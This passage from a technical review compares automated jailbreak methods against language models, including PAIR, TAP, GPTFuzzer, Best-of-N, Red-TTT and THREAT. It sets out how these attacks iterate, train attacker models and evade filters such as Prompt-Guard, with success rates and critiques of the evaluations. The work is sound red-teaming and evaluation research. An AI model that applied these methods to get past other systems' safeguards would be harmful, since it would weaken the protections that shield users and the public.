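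On Mistral, the best version broke 69 of the 100 behaviours, and the versions together broke 88 (a union coverage of 88%). A defender who tested only the best version would miss 19 behaviours that PAIR can break with other instructions. On Qwen, the best version broke 75% and the versions together broke 93%.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal take this as evidence that different instructions work on different behaviours. The data don't establish that, because the union also benefits from extra attempts. Three runs of three rounds can send nine queries, while the best version alone can send three. After three rounds on Mistral, the three versions had failed on 47%, 45% and 31% of behaviours. If their failures were unrelated, all three would fail together on

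$$0.47 \times 0.45 \times 0.31 \approx 6.6\%$$

of behaviours, and union coverage would be about 93%. The actual figure is 88%, so the versions overlapped slightly more than they would by chance. The same is true on Qwen, where chance would give 96.5% and the actual figure is 93%.

Running the authority version three times might have covered as many behaviours as running each version once. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal used single streams to keep repeated sampling out of the comparison between versions, but combining the versions' results reintroduces it. A control with three streams of the same version would settle the question. Union coverage is still useful as a warning to defenders, who need to know which behaviours are exposed whatever the reason.

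#### A cipher-based attack

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal also tested bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target a letter code through examples and then sends the request in that code. They tried 36 settings, varying how many letters the code changed and how many examples the prompt contained. On Mistral, the best setting succeeded on 81% of behaviours and the average was 15.9%, which gives a variant sensitivity of 0.803. Union coverage was 100%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting succeeded on 17% of behaviours, but union coverage was 43%.

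By the paper's definitions, the best setting on Mistral left all 26 letters unchanged, so it encoded nothing. Most settings that did encode the request failed on nearly every behaviour, perhaps because a model of this size can't read the cipher. The high sensitivity may therefore reflect Mistral's ability to read ciphers more than its safeguards.

### A good seed for one model may be a poor one for another

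In the original PAIR experiments, Chao and colleagues found that role-play did best, accounting for 82 of the 88 behaviours that PAIR broke on Vicuna-13B, and that authority endorsement was typically the least effective. In the 2026 tests, by contrast, authority endorsement did best at every depth on both targets, and role-play came last after three rounds.

The attacker model, the judge and the behaviours had also changed. The reversal could equally come from the new targets or from an attacker model that writes better arguments than stories. Either way, an evaluator can't assume that the best instructions from an earlier paper will also be best for a new pair of models.

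The amount of searching also differed, since PAIR runs 30 streams per behaviour by default and the 2026 tests ran one per version. In the original experiments, the other two sets of instructions added only six behaviours to those that role-play had broken. On Mistral, the other two added 19 to the best one's total. This fits the idea that extra attempts can partly make up for a lack of variety in the seed, though the change of models and judges could also explain the difference.

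The success of GPTFuzzer's templates also varied widely by target. On average, 57 of the 77 human-written templates succeeded on a given behaviour against Vicuna-7B, 22 against ChatGPT and about one against Llama-2. Testing seeds only on Vicuna would have given almost no reason to prefer one over another.

#### Taking away the examples

Chao and colleagues also removed parts of the attacker's instructions, with Mixtral attacking Vicuna-13B.

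| Instructions to the attacker | Behaviours broken | Mean queries per success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complete | 93% | 13.0 |
| Without the worked examples | 76% | 14.0 |
| Without the request to assess each attempt | 87% | 14.7 |

Without the examples, the attacker's prompts were more direct and less inventive, and the score fell by 17 points. Chao and colleagues call this loss modest, but it is close to the 19 points that PAIR lost when GPT-3.5 replaced Mixtral as the attacker. The six-point loss from dropping the assessment may not mean much, because the complete instructions scored 93% here and 88% in the paper's main results, with the same attacker and target.

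Removing the examples hardly changed the number of queries per success, but it raised the average from about 18 queries per behaviour to 32 if each failed behaviour used the full 90. By contrast, removing TAP's detailed examples barely lowered its success rate but increased the number of queries it needed. TAP may have recovered because it had more chances to branch out from a weak start. In the GRAF experiments, refinement also raised success for all three kinds of starting path.

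For both PAIR and TAP, these tests measure only the value of the examples. The value of the whole seed could be much larger.

### Why the starting text has such an effect

#### New prompts resemble the old ones

Mutation keeps much of the original prompt, and even GPTFuzzer's operator for writing new scenarios imitates the style of an existing template. Many small changes can take a search far from its seed, but only if it finds a successful prompt at each stage.

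Yu and colleagues' comparison with MasterKey shows that rewriting achieves little without selection. Following MasterKey's method, they asked ChatGPT to rewrite the best human-written template five times. Together, the five versions succeeded on fewer than 20% of behaviours on the Llama-2 models, and across all targets they did about as well as the human-written templates. Yu and colleagues attributed this to the lack of feedback and of varied operators.

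Lochab and colleagues measured the resemblance with BLEU, a score based on the short word sequences two texts share. Prompts from GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN overlapped heavily with their starting templates, whereas VERA's prompts overlapped little with the instructions given to its attacker model. This comparison favours VERA because a template is a draft of the finished prompt, while an attacker model could follow its instructions closely without repeating any of their wording.

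They also compared the prompts for each behaviour with one another, which avoids this problem. VERA's prompts were again more varied. Variety matters to an evaluator who wants to find several weaknesses, since a hundred successful versions of one template may all depend on the same flaw.

#### Failed prompts give the search little to go on

A seed that never works also deprives the search of information. GPTFuzzer doesn't use near misses to guide its search. This explains why its poor templates did so badly when it searched for one behaviour at a time, and why they did better once a success on any of 100 behaviours could guide the search.

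Training an attacker model doesn't remove the problem. VERA adjusts its attacker according to a judge's scores, making high-scoring prompts more likely. Lochab and colleagues report that when the target refuses nearly everything, the scores are all low and give little information for adjusting the attacker. Progress therefore slows most on the most robust targets.

Gradient-based attacks have an advantage because they can compare starting points before the search begins. They work by lowering the loss, a number that falls as the desired reply becomes more probable, and they can calculate it even for a prompt that fails. Early versions started from repeated or random tokens. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) instead started from a suffix that had worked on another request, which made the search converge faster. Andriushchenko and colleagues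 used the same idea in self-transfer.

LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, went further and chose the starting suffix separately for each request. Their program prepares a set of suffixes in advance, calculates the loss for each one on the new request and starts from the one with the lowest loss. On Llama-2, the initial loss predicted well how many steps the attack would need, with a median rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would be a perfect ordering). LeVi and colleagues explain this by showing that successful suffixes shift the model's internal activity in similar directions, so a suffix that worked on one request already produces part of the shift needed for the next.

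A black-box attacker can't calculate the loss, so it has to query the target model to find out which seed is closest to working, as Yu and colleagues did when they screened their 77 templates.

#### Developers have seen the famous templates

The best-known jailbreaks are the easiest for a developer to train against. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 requests in 16 categories that the major providers' policies prohibit. One attack, AIM, was a human-written template popular on a jailbreak-sharing website. It succeeded on 99% of requests against Vicuna and GPT-3.5 and on all of them against DeepSeek-V3, but on none against Llama 3 or Llama 3.1.

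Methods that start from human-written templates often showed the same pattern. GPTFuzzer's success rate fell from 79% on Vicuna to 25% on Llama 3.1, and MasterKey's fell from 88% to 5%. PAIR's fell less, from 76% to 41%. The exception was the random-search attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which also starts from a human-written template but reached 55% on Llama 3.1, the highest rate of any attack on that model.

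On Llama 3.1, plain requests succeeded 39% of the time, but adding AIM, a famous jailbreak template, reduced this to zero. The plain requests did so well largely because the test set includes milder categories, such as political campaigning, that the model often doesn't refuse. The template itself apparently made the model refuse requests it would otherwise have answered.

### Are seeded attacks easier to block?

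Chu and colleagues then added eight defences, separately and all together. Most were filters that inspect the text, including Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that looks for jailbreak prompts. The table gives success rates for each attack, averaged over the models it applied to. The random-search attack is the one by Andriushchenko and colleagues, and COLD is a gradient-based method that produces more fluent text than GCG.

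| Attack | Starts from an existing jailbreak? | No added defence | With Prompt-Guard | With all eight defences |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random search | Yes | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer | Yes | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| MasterKey | Yes | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | No | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| PAIR | No | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| GCG | No | 57% | 12% | 2% |
| COLD | No | 45% | 39% | 17% |

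Prompt-Guard stopped nearly every attack that began with an existing jailbreak, including the one that had done best without added defences, but it barely affected PAIR and TAP. Chu and colleagues explain that prompts derived from a small set of seeds have similar patterns, which differ from those of ordinary requests, so a classifier can easily pick them out.

PAIR and TAP are classed as seedless because neither modifies an existing jailbreak. Both use human-written instructions, but only the attacker model receives them, so the comparison shows the advantage of keeping that text out of the target model's prompt. It doesn't test how an attack would perform without any human-written guidance.

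Seeded prompts may also be detectable by their length. In an earlier version of the study, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the plain requests averaged about 15 tokens and AIM prompts about 383. All four methods that started from human-written jailbreaks produced prompts averaging more than 300 tokens, while PAIR and TAP produced shorter ones.

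Avoiding existing jailbreaks isn't enough to escape detection. GCG avoids them, but a filter for improbable text still reduced its success rate from 57% to 9%. PAIR and TAP have the advantage of producing fluent, varied text.

The success rates are probably too high. According to *JailMeter*, fewer than a third of the responses accepted by this benchmark's judge were real successes, and even plain requests had an average success rate of 42%. The effect of the filters is more reliable than the starting rates, because a blocked prompt produces no response for the judge to misjudge.

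Results with other defences are less one-sided. Lochab and colleagues tested prompts from AutoDAN, GCG and VERA against three of them:

- Llama Guard, a classifier, let through 6.25% of AutoDAN's prompts, 5.06% of GCG's and 17.5% of VERA's. Lochab and colleagues suspect that its training data included the well-known templates.
- SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to several copies of each prompt, did little against AutoDAN. Its prompts still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 58.75% for VERA's and 41.77% for GCG's.
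- RA-LLM, which deletes random parts of the prompt, stopped all of AutoDAN's prompts and nearly all of the others.

A long, repetitive template is easy to recognise, but its length and repetition may also make it hard to disrupt, since it can still work after a few characters are swapped. A defence that looks for familiar jailbreaks could miss an unpublished template. Chu and colleagues took their human-written prompts from a public website, and other seeded methods in the study used similar material. To separate the effect of using a seed from the effect of using a famous one, someone would need to run GPTFuzzer from new, unpublished templates and send the results through the same filters.

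## Does refinement beat sampling again from the same start?

Refinement can beat sampling again from the same start, but few papers run the comparison that would show it. An attack that revises its prompts for 90 queries will usually beat one that sends a single prompt, but part of that lead comes from having 90 chances. Measuring what the revisions add requires a control that uses the same number of queries on fresh prompts. In two such comparisons from 2026, fresh prompts did as well as revised ones or better. Other results from the same year favour revision, though less decisively.

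### The missing control

A default PAIR run has 30 streams of three rounds. A control for refinement would have 90 streams of one round, all with the usual attacker instructions and an empty history. Both versions would have the same seed and the same number of queries, so any difference would come from the feedback. Chao and colleagues didn't run this control. The tests of GRAF also lack a control with an equal number of queries, because GRAF could reword a refused question and so send more queries than the unrefined version.

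If one attempt at a behaviour succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $T$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^T$. When some behaviours in a test set are harder than others, using the average success rate of one attempt as $p$ overestimates the success rate over the whole set after $T$ attempts.

Suppose a target gives tomorrow's forecast for Lisbon on half of all attempts and never gives the forecast for Porto. The average success rate is 25%, so the formula predicts that three attempts will succeed on $1-0.75^3 = 57.8\%$ of behaviours. The actual figure is 43.75%, the average of 87.5% for Lisbon and 0% for Porto. Each extra attempt adds less than the last for Lisbon and nothing for Porto.

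The correct calculation applies the formula to each behaviour and then takes the average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^T\right].$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that one attempt at behaviour $i$ succeeds, and estimating $p_i$ requires many first attempts at every behaviour. When a paper reports only the average of $p_i$, the simple formula still gives an upper limit on the success rate of independent attempts. An attack that exceeds this limit by more than chance would explain must be benefiting from its feedback.

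### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) showed how well sampling can work without feedback. The program makes random changes to the spelling, capitalisation and letter order of a request and sends the result to the target. It repeats this until a judge accepts a response or it has sent $N$ versions. It uses no attacker model, and the target's replies don't affect the next version.

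With 10,000 versions of each of 159 HarmBench requests, the program succeeded on 89% of the requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models. A single plain request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time. Hughes and colleagues checked every apparent success by hand but counted incomplete answers as successes.

They found that the success rate grew with $N$ roughly according to a power law:

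$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was 41% with 100 versions and 78% with 10,000. A curve through these two points has $b \approx 0.28$ and passes through about 62% at 1,000 versions. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 versions predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text, though they tended to be too low for the most vulnerable models.

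This growth is much slower than it would be if all requests were equally hard, since the share of unbroken requests would then shrink exponentially with the number of attempts. The slow growth suggests that some requests succeed within a few attempts while others need thousands.

Success depends on how the samples are produced as well as how many there are. With 500 attempts, randomly altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the same request sent unchanged, depending on the model. The control for a method like PAIR should therefore draw a new prompt for each attempt, because resending an unchanged prompt is too weak a comparison.

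Drawing more responses to the same prompt can still be worthwhile if the prompt is already good. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between improving prompts and sampling responses. They ran PAIR and four other attacks, including GCG and AutoDAN, on 100 HarmBench behaviours and four open-weight models, then drew many responses to the prompts from each stage of the search. Shifting computation to sampling raised success rates by up to 37 points for the same total computation, and many of the optimisation strategies had little effect on how harmful the responses were.

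The size of that gain is partly due to the baseline, in which only one response was judged. That response was generated after the search had finished, with the least random settings. Several of the attacks also use the target's internals, so the result is only indirect evidence about black-box refinement.

### How much depth adds to PAIR

PAIR's original successes were concentrated in the first two rounds of a stream. This doesn't show that refinement fails to help, because independent attempts would produce the same pattern. If every attempt has a 40% chance of success, 100 behaviours yield about 40 successes in the first round, 24 in the second and 14 in the third, because fewer behaviours are left each time.

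A better measure is the share of the remaining behaviours that each round breaks. With independent attempts, this share doesn't rise except by chance, and it usually falls because the easy behaviours are broken first. If it rises by more than chance would explain, the revisions are helping.

The decline that Chao and colleagues saw beyond 50 rounds is harder to dismiss. A longer stream can't undo an earlier success, so very long streams presumably achieved less for the same number of queries. The attacker model had begun to repeat itself, which a fresh stream would have avoided.

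Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, ran PAIR for 15 rounds against Llama-2-7B. Only two successes (11%) came after the third round. After a few refusals, the attacker model tended to drift from the original request. Their own method ranks prompts by how likely each one makes an agreeable reply, then has a language model explain why the better prompts did better. It achieved 37% of its successes after the third round.

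The comparison suggests that refinement runs out of useful information when the target only refuses. But the richer feedback requires token probabilities, which a text-only attacker doesn't have. That feedback also took about 1,900 probability calculations per behaviour, on top of 240 ordinary queries, and neither attack was compared with the same number of fresh prompts.

### Ten adaptive turns against ten first turns

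A Google DeepMind team made that comparison in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). To test its monitoring systems, the team built an iterative attacker modelled on PAIR, which learned after each turn whether its attempt had worked. The team ran the attacker 20 separate times on each of 100 requests, so it could estimate the first turn's success rate and apply the formula separately for each request.

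Ten adaptive turns did no better than repeating the first turn ten times would have. The same was true for two to nine turns, and improving the attacker's instructions did not change either result. Showing the attacker successful and failed attempts from other runs gave refinement a negligible advantage over repetition. The team therefore dropped the extra turns and used a single attempt.

If anything, the estimate understates how well repetition works. A request that fails in all 20 first turns gets an estimated success rate of zero for any number of repeats, although its true rate might be a few per cent. Kramár and colleagues point out that their result doesn't contradict the original PAIR paper, which never tested this baseline. Their result concerns one attacker and one kind of defended system, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from refinement elsewhere.

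### Red-TTT: changing the attacker's weights

PAIR adds each failure to the attacker model's conversation history but leaves the model itself unchanged. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the feedback to train the attacker model during the attack, updating only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. An attack on one behaviour has 15 rounds.

1. The attacker model writes eight prompts.
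2. The program sends them to the target and scores the responses.
3. It adjusts the adapter to make high-scoring prompts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.
4. The adjusted model writes the next eight prompts.

This gives 120 attempts. The program resets the adapter before each new behaviour. The attacker model must be open-weight, but the target only has to return text.

#### The reward

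On a hard behaviour, all eight responses would usually get a 0 from a yes-or-no judge, and the program would have nothing to learn from. Hu and colleagues therefore use a graded reward:

$$r = \rho d + 2p + 0.3e.$$

The largest term, $p$, is the HarmBench classifier's confidence that the response fulfils the behaviour. The term $d$ is the StrongREJECT score. The factor $\rho$ reduces this score if the prompt shares too few words with the behaviour, to discourage the attacker from asking for something easier. The last term, $e$, gives a little credit for a longer response that isn't a refusal.

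Red-TTT also uses the target model for StrongREJECT grading, so it queries the target more often than its stated budget of 120 attempts suggests, although the extra queries are not jailbreak attempts.

#### Favouring the best prompts

An attack needs only one success, so a high average reward is less useful than one excellent prompt. Red-TTT gives prompt $i$ in a group of $n$ the weight

$$A_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}} - \frac{1}{n}.$$

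A positive weight on a prompt makes similar prompts more probable, and a negative weight makes them less probable. The constant $\beta$ rises from one third in the first round to 5 in the last, which concentrates the positive weight on the best prompts. The table shows the effect for four prompts with made-up rewards.

| Reward | Weight in the first round | Weight in the last round |
|---:|---:|---:|
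| 0 | −0.07 | −0.25 |
| 0 | −0.07 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| 2 | +0.10 | +0.67 |

The prompt with a reward of 1.5 is well above average in both cases. Training encourages it in the first round but discourages it in the last because a better one is available. The program also stores the best prompt from each earlier round and includes the top two in later training, without sending them to the target again.

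#### Results

Hu and colleagues attacked four targets, Llama-3-8B, gpt-oss-20b, GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 200 plain HarmBench requests. They used Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker model and tried three starting points. The first is a short, plain instruction to write a jailbreak. The second is ReNeLLM, a scaffold that rewords the request at random and places it in one of three hand-written scenarios. The third is Jailbreak-R1, a version of the attacker model that other researchers had already trained for jailbreaking.

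Their Best-of-N control draws 120 prompts from the unchanged attacker, so it samples whole prompts instead of random misspellings. The table shows results averaged over the four targets.

| Starting point | One attempt | PAIR | TAP | Best-of-N | Red-TTT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain instruction | 5.5% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 38.1% | 57.3% |
| ReNeLLM | 10.0% | 13.8% | 19.9% | 68.3% | 80.9% |
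| Jailbreak-R1 | 10.1% | 13.8% | 13.8% | 61.4% | 79.0% |
| Average | 8.5% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 55.9% | 72.4% |

Red-TTT beat Best-of-N by 9 to 23 points in all twelve combinations of target and starting point. PAIR ranged from 7% to 21% and TAP from 2% to 39%, and both did worse than Best-of-N every time. Feedback therefore helped when it changed the attacker's weights, but the two methods that only added it to the attacker's history did much worse than plain sampling.

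The results also show that an average success rate can be very misleading. With the plain instruction, one attempt succeeded on 7.5% of behaviours against Llama-3-8B, and 120 attempts succeeded on 49%. If every behaviour had the same 7.5% chance on each attempt, 120 attempts would succeed on 99.99% of them.

On that target, Hu and colleagues also let the unchanged attacker keep sampling for 2,048 attempts. It eventually reached the same success rate as Red-TTT, but needed about 17 times as many attempts.

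#### Learning and the starting point

The rewriting scaffold beat the plain instruction by 30 points with Best-of-N, which involves no learning, and by 24 points with Red-TTT, which does. The scaffold with Best-of-N (68.3%) also beat the plain instruction with Red-TTT (57.3%).

Even the narrowing may be mostly an effect of the scale, since a method that already succeeds on 68% of behaviours has less room to improve. On these averages, Red-TTT succeeded on about 31% of the behaviours that Best-of-N had missed from the plain start, and about 40% from the rewriting scaffold. By that measure it gained more from the better start, so fifteen rounds of learning evidently don't replace a good starting prompt.

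#### How solid is the gain?

Red-TTT's reward depends most on the classifier that also decides the final results, so the attacker could learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Hu and colleagues checked for this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge the responses obtained from the plain start.

| Judge | Best-of-N | Red-TTT | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench classifier | 38.1% | 57.3% | 19.1 points |
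| Gemini, same instructions | 25.3% | 34.5% | 9.3 points |
| Gemini, stricter instructions | 18.0% | 25.5% | 7.5 points |

They conclude that the effect survives, and Red-TTT does keep its lead on every target, but the lead shrinks by more than half. With the same-instructions judge, success rates on gpt-oss-20b fell from 27.5% to 3.5% for Best-of-N and from 47.5% to 7.5% for Red-TTT, so most of the original successes on that model were probably false. The relative gain holds up better, as Red-TTT achieves roughly 40% more successes than Best-of-N under either version of the Gemini judge.

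The gain is also sensitive to the method's details. On Llama-3-8B with the plain start, Red-TTT reached 66%. Replacing its weights with ones that favour all above-average prompts lowered this to 50%. Removing the classifier term lowered it to 46%, as did removing the remembered prompts or using three rounds of 40 prompts. Best-of-N, which does not learn, reached 49%, so any one of these changes removed the benefit of learning. Tuning the settings to this one test is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the gains were consistent across the other eleven combinations.

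### Was the attacker too weak for PAIR and TAP?

PAIR's average of 13.8% after 120 attempts is suspiciously low, given that a single attempt averaged 8.5%. In several combinations, PAIR or TAP did worse than a single attempt. The starting point made no difference to PAIR's average, though it changed the Best-of-N result by as much as 30 points. Some part of PAIR's refinement loop seems to have limited its performance.

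The result may well depend on the attacker model. In PAIR and TAP, it must follow long instructions, interpret a growing history and answer in a fixed format, while in Best-of-N with the plain instruction it only has to write a prompt. A model with seven billion parameters might be much better at the simpler task.

Sabbaghi and colleagues tested how the choice of attacker model affects success against Llama-3-8B. PAIR succeeded on 20% of behaviours with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and 66% with the larger Mixtral, while TAP rose from 18% to 76%. Tan and colleagues also used Mixtral, and with only ten queries PAIR reached 39% and TAP 67% on GPT-4.1-mini. Hu and colleagues used the 7B attacker on the same target and, with 120 attempts, got no more than 17% with PAIR and 39% with TAP. Tan's and Hu's teams took their behaviours from different test sets, but both used HarmBench's classifier.

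Another possible cause is false positives from the judge that guides the search. PAIR and TAP use a separate judge for this, which scores on a ten-point scale, and a false positive could end the search too early. This happened in TAP's original tests, when its success rate fell to 4%.

So the Red-TTT experiment is a fair test of refinement with a small attacker model, but a poor guide to what PAIR and TAP can do. A better attacker wouldn't necessarily make refinement win, because it would also write better first prompts. A weak attacker is less likely to explain the DeepMind result, since that team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the prompts in its final, single-attempt version.

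Better feedback might also help. Tan and colleagues' own method, JSB, gives the attacker separate scores for the relevance, specificity and completeness of each response. If a response is promising, the attacker works on its specificity or completeness, whichever is weaker. If progress stops, the attacker switches strategy. JSB reached 78% on GPT-4.1-mini with ten queries. However, it runs six threads in parallel. If the threads take turns, six of the ten queries go to opening prompts and only four to revisions, so much of JSB's lead over TAP could come from the variety of its opening prompts.

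### Where refinement appears to win

A small attacker can refine successfully against some targets. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* tested single-stream PAIR with an eight-billion-parameter attacker. With the authority instructions, the attacker's success rate on Mistral-7B rose from 24% after one round to 47% after two and 69% after three. Three independent first-round attempts would have reached at most $1-0.76^3 = 56\%$.

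This comparison is valid only if the rates are cumulative, meaning that the 69% includes behaviours broken in the first two rounds. The paper doesn't say so directly, but its figures strongly suggest it. Together, the three sets of instructions broke 88% of behaviours at a depth of three, and adding the results from shallower depths left the total at 88%. On Qwen3-0.6B, both figures were 93%. If the depths had been separate runs, the shallower ones would almost certainly have broken a few behaviours that the deeper ones missed.

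The same calculation for all three sets of instructions gives these results after three rounds:

| Instructions | Mistral-7B, limit for independent attempts | Mistral-7B, PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B, limit for independent attempts | Qwen3-0.6B, PAIR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Role-play | 47% | 53% | 63% | 61% |
| Logical appeal | 43% | 55% | 67% | 64% |
| Authority endorsement | 56% | 69% | 73% | 75% |

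PAIR beat the upper limit for independent attempts with every set of instructions on Mistral, but with only one on Qwen. The true figures for independent attempts are probably lower than these limits, so the Qwen results aren't evidence against refinement.

With 100 behaviours, chance could account for much of this. The first-round rate of 24% has a standard error of about four points, and the 56% limit calculated from it has one of about seven. PAIR's 13-point lead with the authority instructions is a little under twice its standard error, and those instructions were also the most successful of the three. Chance is a less likely explanation because all three results on Mistral are in the same direction, although they share the same behaviours.

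The share of remaining behaviours broken in each round also supports refinement. Across the three sets of instructions, PAIR broke 20% of behaviours on Mistral in the first round, 25% of those left in the second and 32% of those left in the third. With independent attempts, the share should have fallen, because the behaviours left after each round would be harder to break. On Qwen, the share rose from 31% to 37% and then fell to 23%, which suggests that the first revision helped and the second helped less.

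These targets are small and weakly defended, so their failed responses may often have contained partial answers that the attacker could build on. A well-defended target mostly gives similar refusals. This difference would explain why refinement helped here but not in the DeepMind test, though no one has run both comparisons with the same attacker.

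## What happens when the objective is specific and has many conditions?

Suppose the evaluator in the Lisbon example now accepts a forecast only if it gives tomorrow's temperatures and the chance of rain in a two-column table, and only if the prompt is under fifty words. Each condition is easy to meet alone, but a yes-or-no judge returns 0 until a prompt meets all of them at once. The main remedies give the search an easier goal first. No one has yet tested whether the seed also matters more for such objectives.

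### Targeted and untargeted objectives

An untargeted objective is met if the target model breaks any of its instructions, while a targeted objective requires a particular violation. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, use both kinds to train an attacker model at OpenAI. In some of their tasks, a developer has told the target model never to reveal a PIN, or to put text into a fixed structure. Most benchmark behaviours fall between the two kinds, since they name a subject but accept many different answers.

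An evaluator can make an objective more specific in several ways:

- The answer must be complete and correct. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) count a response as a success only if it meets every criterion in a strict scoring guide.
- The output must have a fixed form, such as an exact sentence, a data structure or a call to a particular tool.
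- The prompt must be short or fluent, or must fit where the attacker can place it. Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that break such rules, even if they work.
- One prompt must work for many requests, as a template does.
- The attack must keep working over several steps. Davies reserves the term "universal jailbreak" for one that lets a user carry out a harmful process requiring many interactions with the model.

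The last condition is stricter than it looks. If the process needs ten successful interactions in a row, a jailbreak that works in 90% of interactions will complete it only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the time, unless the user can retry.

### Why each condition makes the search harder

If an objective has $k$ independent conditions and a prompt meets each with probability $q$, it meets all of them with probability $q^k$. A search that draws fresh prompts then needs $1/q^k$ queries on average to succeed once. The table shows the effect for $q = 0.5$.

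| Conditions | Chance that one prompt succeeds | Average queries needed | Chance of success within 90 queries |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | almost 100% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 32 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 8% |

Real conditions are rarely independent. A target that has stopped refusing may go on to give a complete answer in the right format, which makes success more common than the formula predicts. Success can also be less common than predicted, for instance if a heavily disguised request gets past the refusal but produces a vaguer answer.

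Besides raising the number of queries, having many conditions can leave the search without useful feedback. With ten conditions, a batch of 64 prompts would contain no success about 94% of the time. A yes-or-no judge would then give every prompt a 0, including any that met nine conditions, so the scores wouldn't show which prompts to build on. Researchers call this a sparse reward. Burzyński and colleagues point out that it gives reinforcement learning nothing to compare, and Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) warn in *AgentVigil* that it can reduce fuzzing to a random search.

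Now suppose that the judge reports which conditions a prompt has met, and that the search can keep those met while it works on the next. Each condition takes an average of $1/q$ queries, so all $k$ take $k/q$. For ten conditions and $q = 1/2$, that is 20 queries instead of 1,024. This is the best case, because in practice a change that fixes the format may bring back the refusal.

### Drift

A search drifts when it finds a prompt that the target accepts only because the prompt no longer asks for the objective. The search for Lisbon's forecast, for example, might start asking about the city's climate instead. The target would answer, but the answer wouldn't include tomorrow's temperatures. PAIR tends to drift in this way after several refusals, and TAP discards off-topic prompts to prevent it.

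A search drifts from its objective more easily if it rewards prompts for looking harmless, as THREAT does (Sakib, Kar and Das, 2026, *Adversarial Reframing*). THREAT starts with a request that the target model refuses, then repeats four steps.

1. A language model rewrites the request in five ways, each guided by a rewriting instruction picked at random from a prepared list.
2. The program discards any version that leads to a refusal.
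3. It keeps versions whose similarity to the earlier prompt, measured by comparing numerical representations of the two texts, is between 0.05 and 0.98.
4. It selects the version that a safety classifier or language model rates as safest. If the rating exceeds 0.95, the search stops. Otherwise that version becomes the starting point for the next round.

The THREAT method nearly eliminated GPT-4o's refusals on two datasets. GPT-4o refused 846 of 1,390 requests in a dataset about information hazards, but only 15 after THREAT had rewritten them. On a dataset about system risks, refusals fell from 674 to 5.

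A lower refusal rate doesn't show that the answers still served the original purpose, and the design does little to prevent drift. A minimum similarity of 0.05 excludes almost nothing. The algorithm also compares each version with the previous one, not with the original request (although the paper's description of the steps mentions the original). If three successive rewrites each have a similarity of 0.9 to the version before and all move in the same direction, the last has a similarity of only about 0.22 to the original. In the paper's own example, a request for help promoting hate speech becomes a question about how to avoid accidentally causing social division.

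Sakib and colleagues checked whether the answers were closer to unsafe or safe reference answers. For the five system-risk topics they list, 265 answers were closer to the unsafe references and 234 (47%) to the safe ones. Similar wording is only a rough guide to harm, but with so many answers closer to the safe references, many of the prompts had probably drifted from the objective.

THREAT was also tested on HarmBench behaviours with two versions of the judge. One required the answer to carry out the request, and the other only required it not to challenge the request.

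| Target | THREAT, answer must carry out the request | THREAT, answer must not challenge it | Adversarial Reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 72.8% | 72.5% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B-RR | 64.4% | 67.8% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B-v2-RR | 54.1% | 70.3% | 70% |

Adversarial Reasoning, by Sabbaghi and colleagues, ranks prompts by the probability of an agreeable reply. On Mistral, THREAT matches it under the looser judge but trails by 16 points under the stricter one. The figures for Adversarial Reasoning are identical to those in its original paper, which tested 50 behaviours and checked the successes by hand. THREAT's percentages can't come from a single run on 50 behaviours, so the two methods were probably tested differently.

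### Partial credit and relevance checks

Partial credit rewards a prompt for meeting some of the conditions. Adversarial Reasoning gives the best evidence that this helps, since its method kept finding jailbreaks in later rounds, when PAIR had almost stopped. When Sabbaghi and colleagues reversed the ranking of the prompts before a language model analysed them, the success rate fell. The ranking evidently carried useful information, so the extra analysis alone doesn't explain the gain.

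Partial credit helps only if the prompts the search produces get different scores. Burzyński and colleagues use a judge that scores from 0 to 100 but gives no points for general discussion or for merely not refusing. Against a well-defended target, nearly every early prompt therefore scores 0, just as it would with a yes-or-no judge. A finer scale also does little when the objective is simple. TAP, for example, did equally well with yes-or-no scores. Red-TTT avoids identical zeros by using a classifier's confidence, which can differ even between two failed attempts.

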